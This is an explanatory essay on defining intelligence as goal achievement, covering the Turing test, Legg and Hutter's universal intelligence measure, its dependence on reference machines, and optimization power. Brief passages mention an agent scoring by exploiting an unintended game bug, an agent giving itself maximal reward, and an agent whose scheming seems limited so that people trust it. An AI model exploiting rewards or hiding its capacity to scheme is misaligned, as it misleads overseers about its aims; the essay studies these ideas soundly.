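# Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rather than as human-like thought

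## What is at issue in defining intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do not agree on what "intelligence" means. Some consider a system intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals in many different situations, whatever goes on inside it. Others consider a system intelligent when it resembles human beings in its abilities, its thought processes or traits such as understanding. People complained about the word before there were electronic computers. In 1927, the psychologist Charles Spearman wrote that it had "so many meanings that finally it has none" (quoted in Pantsar, 2025, *Intelligence is not deception*). The choice of definition matters in practice because people use the word to forecast what future machines will be like.

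One forecast is that a superintelligent machine would be wise. Wisdom can be defined as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", a line from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that is reproduced on organism.earth's *Nick Bostrom* page. Whether the forecast is worth anything then depends on what "superintelligent" means.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom. On that definition, the forecast that a superintelligence will be wise is trivially true, because a machine without wisdom would not count as one, whatever else it could do.

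A later wording of his, which Wilks (2019) quotes, no longer mentions wisdom. It requires only that the intellect greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". The word "many" is there because computers have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess. Under this wording the forecast is doubtful, because judging what is important could be an exception. Somebody would have to show that a machine good in the other domains must also be good at judging what is important.

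The forecast fails as a general rule under a third definition. In 1991 the engineer James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate action is whatever raises the probability of success. In *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, Frasca-Spada applies this definition to an AI agent that played the old computer game Q*bert. The agent discovered an unintended consequence of the original programmer's shortcuts and scored many points with moves that looked random to expert observers. She finds that the agent seems to qualify as intelligent under Albus's definition, but also looks like a mindless caricature of intelligence as people commonly understand it, and nobody would call it wise. We can't tell from one game how a far more capable machine would turn out, but we can conclude that being intelligent in Albus's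 sense doesn't imply being wise.

Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, starts from another of Bostrom's later definitions, which mentions only cognitive performance, and suggests that intelligence at its highest may favour kindness and cooperation. Part of his support is that the most intelligent people tend, in his opinion, to be among the kindest. But this is evidence about people, and Rafizadeh himself points out that human intelligence comes with an evolutionary inheritance that a machine need not share. He uses this point against those who expect machines to seek dominance, but it counts equally against expecting them to be kind.

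The meaning of "intelligence" can also shift within an argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's 2014 book, claims that he uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence. When the meaning shifts, an author can prove something about intelligence in one sense and draw a conclusion about it in another, without any single step looking wrong.

### Reporting, stipulating and refining

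People may offer definitions for different purposes, and a flaw that ruins a definition for one purpose can be harmless for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Definitions* (2008) describes the main kinds of definition.

A descriptive definition reports how people already use a word, so it is open to objection if it doesn't fit that use. The usual test is to look for counterexamples, first among actual cases and then among possible ones. For example, "the first President of the United States" picks out George Washington, but someone else might have held the office first. The distinction matters for intelligence because, as long as humans were the only highly intelligent things anyone had met, a definition based on human traits could fit every known case and still be wrong for a machine that nobody had yet made.

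The ordinary use of a word also changes over time. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, refused to define "think" by common usage, because the question of whether machines can think would then be settled by a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. A poll can show how people use a word in a given year, but not what a machine will do. Turing predicted that by the end of the century usage would have changed enough that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

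A stipulative definition assigns a meaning and makes no claim about earlier use, so poor fit with usage is no objection to it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the invented word "raimex", which means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then necessary and certain that raimexes are rational, and nobody has to examine one to know it. Logicians do require a stipulative definition to be conservative, which means that adding it must not let anyone prove a claim in the old vocabulary that nobody could prove before. This requirement shows where the forecast about wisdom goes wrong on Bostrom's 1998 definition. Anyone may stipulate that "superintelligent" includes "wise", but no fact about machines follows. Critics make much the same objection to definitions modelled on humans in general, which is that they make claims true by definition.

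Stipulating a definition of intelligence is legitimate when the author does so openly. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examines the argument that machines might design ever more intelligent machines, and he stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence consists of behaviour and dispositions to behave. A reader who thinks that real intelligence requires consciousness can accept this definition and follow the argument, but cannot infer from its conclusion that the machines would be conscious.

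Between these lies what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication: refining a concept for a purpose. An explication keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The standard example comes from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair by

⟨x, y⟩ = {{x}, {x, y}}.

Mathematicians need ordered pairs to satisfy only the condition that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v. The definition meets this condition. It also has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair, which nobody ordinarily means by "ordered pair", but this is not an objection because the definition still provides what mathematicians need. An explication fails when it gives up a use that mattered or does not serve its author's purpose.

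Most serious definitions of intelligence are best read as explications, and this changes what counts as a good criticism. The objection "That is not what the word means" is strong against a definition that reports usage, but irrelevant to one that stipulates a meaning. A critic of an explication must also show that the part of the meaning it leaves out was central, given the definition's purpose.

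### Agent, environment and goal

Goal-based definitions use three terms, which a thermostat can illustrate. An *agent* is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, as a thermostat does when it reads the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, here the room, the boiler and the weather outside. The *goal* is the outcome used to score the agent's actions, here a room at 20 degrees. In the formal models, the environment also supplies a reward, a number the agent receives as a measure of how well it is doing.

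None of these terms implies a mind. As Frasca-Spada recalls, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that beliefs can be ascribed to a thermostat, but one can score a thermostat against a target temperature whether or not he was right. An agent does not need a physical body either. She quotes the computer scientist Nello Cristianini, for whom the body is whatever lets the agent affect its environment and be affected by it, so a program that trades shares has one.

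Even a very simple system can therefore be an agent, but being a capable one takes more. Suppose someone leaves a window open in January. The thermostat runs the boiler without stopping, and the room stays cold. A person with the same goal of keeping the room warm shuts the window, and if the boiler breaks down, she lights a fire or calls a plumber. On a goal-based definition, the person is more intelligent because she can achieve that goal despite a far wider range of problems.

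### Two families of definition

A *goal-based definition* defines intelligence as success at achieving goals, however the agent achieves them. A *human-modelled definition* defines it by likeness to human abilities, thought processes or traits. This division simplifies one that Pantsar summarises from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They sort approaches by whether the standard is human beings or rationality in a wider sense, and by whether it applies to behaviour or to internal processes. Goal-based definitions apply the standard of rationality to behaviour, while human-modelled ones apply the human standard to behaviour or internal processes. A fourth position is that intelligence is correct reasoning, no matter who does it. Some of those who require "understanding" may hold this position rather than a human-modelled one.

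A definition of intelligence can use humans as a yardstick without requiring human-like thought. Chalmers calls a system "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He compares systems with people, but he measures intelligence by behaviour. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence relies more on a human model. He left open what a superintelligence consists of and whether it is conscious, yet he excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they do worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That is true, but it is an odd reason to mark down a group that can do so much that no individual can. Bostrom's fields come from what a single human brain does well, whereas someone measuring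 by goals would ask what the scientific community can bring about.

Goal-based definitions have drawbacks too. Frasca-Spada likes that they cover animals and plants, whose adaptations people routinely fail to recognise as intelligent. A moth eating its way through a Kashmiri embroidery is, from its own point of view, presumably acting intelligently. But she also finds this conception of intelligence "pared down" and too quantitative, and she suspects that it has no proper place for the embroidery itself, Donatello's statues or most of philosophy. This seems right as a complaint about ordinary usage. Whether it counts against an explication depends on the explication's purpose, and someone who wants to know what a machine could do to its surroundings may not need one that accounts for art and philosophy.

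### Imitation, surpassing and achievement, 1950 to 1976

Three early proposals show how the human element gradually shrank. The oldest is the imitation game, which Turing offered in place of a definition, though later writers have often treated it as one. Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing* that a first, restricted version had appeared in Turing's earlier paper "Intelligent Machinery". In the 1950 version, a man and a woman give typed answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

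In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. A quick, correct answer would be better for nearly any other purpose, but here it could reveal that the player is a machine. Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well.

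The reply helps only machines that pass the test, not capable machines that fail because they are unlike people. Pantsar reads Turing as chiefly worried about failing to recognise an intelligent machine, and the test does not reduce that risk for unfamiliar kinds of intelligence. Passing has not counted for much either, since researchers mostly treated it as unimportant when the chatbot Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed in 2014. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, whom Pantsar quotes, has asked why a test of intelligence should depend on deceiving somebody when one could just set the machine some tasks and see how it does.

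The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine without requiring it to deceive anyone. In the definition, which Chalmers quotes, the machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It has to beat people at human activities but need not resemble them while doing so. Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and that man would probably build it in his own image, but he did not make either expectation part of the definition.

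Good's argument depends heavily on the word "all" in his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The first step follows from Good's explicit definition, so the open question is whether anyone will build a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design. A machine that surpassed them at everything except design would not fit the definition, and his argument would not apply to it.

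In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in March 1976, the computer scientists Newell and Simon wrote that we measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends in the face of variations, difficulties and complexities" in its task environment. The difficulty is essential to the measure. They observed that when a task is narrow, the designer can foresee all the variations, and it becomes hard to see that computer science is aiming at intelligence. A thermostat normally has such a task. They added that we can recognise intelligent action by its effects, whether or not a human performs it.

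Newell and Simon also had a theory of the mechanism behind intelligence, which they kept separate from their measure of it. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They insisted that this was an empirical claim and could be false. It could be false only because they had not defined intelligence as symbol manipulation, since under that definition no machine of another design could have counted against it. They still used people as a standard for scope, because by "general" intelligent action they meant action of the same scope as we see in people. That standard sets how wide a range of situations a system must cope with, but not how it must cope with them.

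These dates count against the reasonable suspicion that people worried about dangerous AI invented the goal-based definition to suit their case. A later editor's note to Ashby (1956) connects that article with the thought that the essence of intelligence may be selection, in which case a program that selects for us amplifies our intelligence. Newell and Simon's measure followed in 1976 and Albus's in 1991, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form in 2007. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about machines whose capabilities might far surpass those of humanity as a whole. Their work, part of the alignment literature on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, appeared 36 years after Newell and Simon's measure.

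An old definition can still be a bad one, and ordinary usage can't settle whether to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals or as human-like thought, because it developed around people and other animals. The choice has to depend on purpose, which here means finding the definition that most helps us judge systems that may reach their results in ways no person would.

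## How can intelligence be defined as success across many environments?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter arrived at their definition of intelligence by collecting other people's. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, including their own, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence, which defines intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

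Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success across many environments leaves out understanding, which 12 of the 18 definitions they collected from reference works and groups of experts mention. None of the 18 they collected from AI researchers mentions it. Legg and Hutter left the word out because they consider understanding implicit, as a capacity that helps an agent succeed in many environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their longer paper that puts the definition into mathematical form, treats a statement signed by 52 experts in the same way. The experts listed reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be the effect of such capacities, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. The omission doesn't matter to a reader who cares about effects, but one who thinks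 that intelligence essentially involves understanding will object that the definition drops a central use of the word, and the dictionary definitions partly support that objection.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much time an agent should get. A child could be considered less intelligent than an adult because she knows less, or more intelligent because she learns faster. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have seen it before, and someone who solves it after a very long time may have just tried every possibility. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

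### From a loop of rewards to one number

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation o and a reward r, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent answers with an action a. Their exchange produces a history:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent, written π, is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the history so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The model does not specify how either works internally, so π could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.

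In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps both coins, for a reward of $1. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an agent that keeps guessing one is right in only 32%. An intelligent agent would notice the bias and change its guess to two.

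Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that every agent understands language. A researcher can't explain a test to a rat but can feed it when it does the right thing. They acknowledge the drawback that the score then mixes the ability to work out what the task is with the ability to solve it.

The next step is to turn a stream of rewards into one number. Which agent scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose that one agent gets 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, their totals are 90 and 36. After 640 rounds the totals are equal, and from then on the explorer is ahead.

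The standard solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this solution because, for every planning horizon, some task needs a longer one. Instead, they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and defined the agent's success in an environment as

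V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

Here E stands for the expected value, which is the average over every way the interaction could go, weighted by probability.

The coin game meets this condition if the stakes shrink, for example by starting at 1/2 and halving each round. Against fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head has V = 0.5. Against the biased coins it has V = 0.32, while an agent that guesses two heads from the start has V = 0.64. An agent that needs ten rounds to notice the bias gains almost nothing by doing so, because only about a thousandth of the total reward is left. In a different environment, the rewards might not begin until the thousandth round. A good agent therefore has to cope with every environment, whenever its rewards arrive.

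### Weighting the environments

By "a wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter mean every computable environment that meets the limit on total reward. An environment is computable if a program could work out its probabilities, given enough time and memory. Coin tosses qualify because a program can calculate the odds, even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter add that no law of standard physics fails this condition.

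There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They illustrate the principle with an IQ-style question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 next. Both rules fit the data, and people answer 10 because its rule is simpler.

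To measure simplicity, they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something:

K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x},

where p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length and U is the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the program. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print them. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

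Each environment then receives the weight 2^(−K(μ)). This is the probability of hitting on its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for every bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. Multiplying the agent's success in each environment by that environment's weight and adding up the results gives the agent's *universal intelligence*, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

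Legg and Hutter could not calculate this sum for real agents, but they argued for a ranking of some simple ones. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. An agent ranks higher if it keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It does better because nearly every environment has some pattern it can exploit with such a table. An agent that remembers two rounds does better still, for example in an environment that rewards it only when it changes its action from the previous round.

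Planning ahead also helps. In their playground example, an agent can rest at the foot of a slide for a small reward or climb the slide for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and receives sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. Only an agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs on purpose.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below the agent with the table. Deep Blue can only play chess, and the measure gives very little weight to environments as complex as chess. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher. By contrast, people could hardly score badly under a definition modelled on human thought.

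### AIXI, and why nobody can calculate the score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history, giving more weight to those that are simpler and that better account for that history. It then calculates the outcomes of every possible course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

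AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent under Υ, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same weights. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also treats the result as unsurprising given how the measure works.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To be certain that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run for a very long time and others never stop, and no procedure can always distinguish the two. Any program that describes the environment gives an upper limit on K, but you cannot always rule out a shorter one. Even if K were known, working out all the expected rewards would take far too long.

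Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This argument seems right, and it applies to intelligence too, because a developer could build a program that did well on a fixed list of tasks and could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter also left limits on computing resources out of their definition, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

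Researchers still use the measure as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats intelligence as a continuum of Legg and Hutter's scores, which avoids the need for an exact threshold for superintelligence. It places AIXI at the far end as the theoretical limit, citing the 2007 paper and Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis. It describes the score as an average over all computable tasks, but the average is heavily weighted, and the weights can determine which agent scores higher.

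### A toy case with two reference machines

Suppose that only three environments exist: a coin game, a maze and chess. On some reference machine, their shortest programs take 2, 4 and 6 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in the coin game and nothing in the other two. A generalist gets 0.6 in the coin game and 0.9 in both the maze and chess. Their scores are:

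Υ(specialist) = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

Υ(generalist) = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.0625 × 0.9 + 0.0156 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22

The specialist wins despite failing completely in two of the three environments, because the coin game carries 76% of the total weight and a perfect score in it is worth more than good scores in all three. The informal definition refers to a wide range of environments, but in the formula each environment counts only in proportion to its weight.

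Now suppose a different reference machine has a built-in instruction for chess, so that chess takes 2 bits and the coin game takes 6.

| | Coin game | Maze | Chess | Specialist's Υ | Generalist's Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | | |
| Weight on the first machine | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Weight on the second machine | 0.0156 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.29 |

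The generalist now scores about 18 times as much as the specialist, although only the language for describing the games has changed. A smaller change would also put the generalist ahead. If the coin game took 3 bits on the first machine instead of 2, the specialist would score 0.125 and the generalist about 0.145. The value of Υ therefore depends on both the agent and the reference machine, so two people can agree on everything the agents do and still disagree about which is more intelligent.

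A well-known theorem puts a loose limit on this effect. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs by using a translation program of some fixed length c, so changing machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits. A few bits hardly matter for a string whose shortest program is a million bits long. But the weights in Υ are powers of two, so a change of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. In the toy case, c is 4 and the factor is 16. The change matters most for the environments with the shortest programs, because each of them carries the most weight.

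Realistic machines would differ in less contrived ways. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) give the example of a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, on which environments built out of lists have short programs and so count for more. On a machine like Prolog, a logic programming language, environments with logical rules would count for more. An engineer who wanted a higher score would therefore improve the agent at lists if the machine were like Lisp, and at logic if it were like Prolog.

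### How far can the choice of machine change the ranking?

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that there is no general guarantee against the choice of machine changing agents' relative intelligence. They used the same basic measure, but with discounted rewards and a slightly wider class of environments.

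Their main construction is a set of weights they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, even a bad one, they can give a great deal of weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. An AIXI that starts with these weights will follow the policy as long as it yields a little reward, because it expects any deviation to be disastrous. It therefore never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards. When predicting the next bit of a sequence, such an AIXI may get only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

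Leike and Hutter drew three conclusions about the measure from such constructions:

- An AIXI built with bad weights can score as close as you like to the minimum on a measure with ordinary weights.
- A measure with bad weights can give an ordinary AIXI a score near 0 while other agents score near 1. To get this result, put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action forfeits all future reward and any other first action earns full reward for ever.
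- For any computable policy, some choice of weights gives it nearly the highest score. The policy of doing nothing is no exception.

They called Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective", though they thought AIXI might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but it is hard to say what a natural one is. One proposal is to require a short translation program between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. By their figures, a machine for the dogmatic prior can simulate an ordinary machine with a program of about 10 bits, if the prior has AIXI stick to the silly policy whenever that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. Translation in the other direction takes a longer program, but its length depends partly on the complexity of the policy, so a simple silly policy keeps it shorter.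 Someone also still has to choose the ordinary machine. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for a stable way of ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

Leike and Hutter also showed that this problem can't be avoided by comparing agents only when the choice of machine makes no difference. One agent would score higher than another on any machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. But no agent does this across all computable environments. Any two agents that behave differently choose different actions in some situation. One computable environment leads both agents to that situation, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and none for the second's. Another environment does the reverse, so each agent does better than the other in some environment.

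These results do not prove that switching between two sensible machines would much change the Υ scores of the agents people actually build. But they leave Υ without a neutral way to weight environments. The mathematics does not determine which environments matter, so people have to decide that before they can use Υ to rank two agents with different strengths.

### Do simple environments deserve the most weight?

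Some unequal weighting of environments is unavoidable. Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no method beats any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that they do not weight all environments equally. This also shows how much their measure depends on the weights, because with equal weights there might be no difference in intelligence to measure.

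It does not follow that the weights should favour simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. Appealing to it is somewhat circular. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents which prefer simple hypotheses will do well on average, and those agents then do well on the measure because of that weighting. Whether preferring simple hypotheses also leads to success in the actual world is an empirical question.

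The appeal also makes the definition depend on expected rather than actual success. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points in turn to each of twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" A player gets the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to answer "yes". But in round thirteen the questioner shoots anyone who answers "yes", so a dim player who never noticed the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer. They are surely right, since the player had no way of knowing about the shooting. But one can agree with them and still think the weights should reflect what usually happens in our world rather than the length of programs.

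Simple environments can be hard to succeed in, so the objection that they are too easy to tell us anything about intelligence is weaker. K measures the length of an environment's shortest description, not its difficulty. The rules of the board game Go are short, yet playing it well took people centuries of study. A very complex environment can also be trivial, as in Legg and Hutter's example of one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

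The more serious problem is that an agent might score well by solving millions of tiny abstract puzzles, yet do badly in a laboratory or a market, which would take much longer programs to describe and so count for less. Legg and Veness suggest choosing a complex reference machine that closely resembles the structure of the real world, so that the probability of meeting a given challenge in the test would match its probability in reality. They did not do this themselves because such machines are far harder to develop. But their suggestion is better for judging what a machine could do to its surroundings, even if the test could no longer be called universal.

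### Goals as rewards

In ordinary life, a goal is an outcome someone wants, but in the formula, the agent's only goal is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds. A dog in training always wants the treat, but the trainer can make the treat depend on almost any trick. Similarly, an environment could reward an agent for winning at chess or writing a good novel.

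Legg and Hutter concede that their model is inaccurate in having the environment reward the agent. When a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside the person, which suggests that reward belongs to the agent. But an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that assesses the state of the environment and rewards the agent. Legg and Hutter merged the goal system with the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

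This simplification does little harm when measuring how well an agent pursues goals that somebody sets, but it leaves out the choice of goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whose definition is in the collection, described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, and noted that people want different things. By his definition, a student who gives up law for basketball and succeeds is intelligent. Υ does not measure her decision, because the environment already determines what counts as success. The formula also does not predict what a real machine would want, since the tester supplies the goal.

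### Ability and motivation

The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry". Legg and Hutter's formula includes these effects. Suppose a girl takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, but leaves half the answers blank because it doesn't interest her. By Burt's standard, her result understates her intelligence, but under the formula the test is an environment in which she did badly, which lowers her score just as inability would.

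Legg and Hutter considered an agent that has no desire to use its intelligence. They replied that its intelligence would be unobservable and, more importantly, would have no practical consequences. But the agent may use the same ability tomorrow on something it cares about, and then the ability will have consequences.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who rephrased the definition as success at a broad range of cognitive tasks, did not see why the uninterested child is a problem. He argued from the formal model, in which the environment includes the goal in the form of a reward, so each environment is effectively a task. The agent's body is also part of the environment. The agent only sends it instructions, so a stronger robot body does not make the agent more intelligent. Ngo would still prefer a definition based on cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. He thinks it would be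 more useful for understanding advanced AI, even if it ranked every agent in the same order.

Ngo's answer is right about agents that pursue the reward, but the formula also scores agents that don't. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises reward. It needs all of AIXI's ability, because avoiding reward is just as hard as collecting it. Yet it gets the lowest score of any agent, below one that acts at random.

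A high score is therefore better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. An agent can't get a high score through effort alone, but it may get a low score either because it can't do the tasks or because it wasn't pursuing the reward. To learn what an agent could do, researchers have to ask how it would perform if it had the goal being tested. Animal researchers handle this by testing hungry animals with food as the reward. It is much harder to tell whether a machine's poor result shows a lack of ability when nobody knows its goals for sure.

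If intelligence is success across environments, then by definition more intelligence cannot make an agent less successful overall. Whether more memory or longer planning makes an agent more successful is an empirical question, and the answer could sometimes be no. For example, people might trust an agent whose ability to scheme is visibly limited, and offer it deals that they would refuse to a cleverer one. If such a handicap raised success on balance across all environments, a supporter of the definition would have to call the handicapped agent more intelligent. Ngo accepts that if adding a normally useful trait made agents do worse overall, it would have made them less intelligent. This is consistent, but under this definition "intelligence helps agents achieve their goals" is true whatever the world is like, so it cannot serve as evidence for anything.

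### Approximating the measure in practice

The need for a test that suits machines was clear before 2007. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as a person on ordinary IQ tests. The programs would have been nearly useless outside such questions, so the experiment is good evidence that an IQ score does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

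The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had by then developed the C-test, which Legg and Hutter regard as a relative of their own measure. It asks the test-taker to complete sequences of letters and grades each question by complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j, …" has complexity 9 and the answer is m, while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, …" has complexity 14 and the answer is d. Because nobody can calculate K, Hernández-Orallo used a variant that counts a program's running time as well as its length. He also chose questions with one answer much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. Legg and Hutter report that people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only observes the sequence and never acts on it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a C-test that uses large language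 models as its reference.

Legg and Veness came closer to the formula itself with a test that they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Their reference machine was based on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and they generated environments by writing programs at random. A program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often and the weights take care of themselves. The estimate is then a plain average over N sampled programs:

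Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ),

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the total reward that the agent collected in a single trial with program pᵢ.

Legg and Veness made several compromises to get this to work. Some programs never stop, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. Rewards ran from −100 to +100 over trials of a fixed length, instead of adding up to at most 1. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

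Legg and Veness then tested several artificial agents and judged the scores sensible. They had expected the choice of reference machine to matter, though perhaps not enough to make a useful test impossible, and the result is somewhat encouraging. But they tried only one reference machine, and another might have ranked the same agents differently.

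## How can optimization power be measured, and why divide it by resources?

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. A more modest approach is to ask how likely it is that chance alone would produce a result at least as good as one the agent achieved. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using this approach in his blog post *Optimization* to measure *optimization power*, which is how far an agent pushes outcomes toward those it ranks highly.

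His main example is a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a car. Most of the arrangements that would run would be worse cars. For example, if you shuffled the parts of the air conditioner, it would nearly always stop working. The designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least as good as the Corolla, even though it is not the best possible car.

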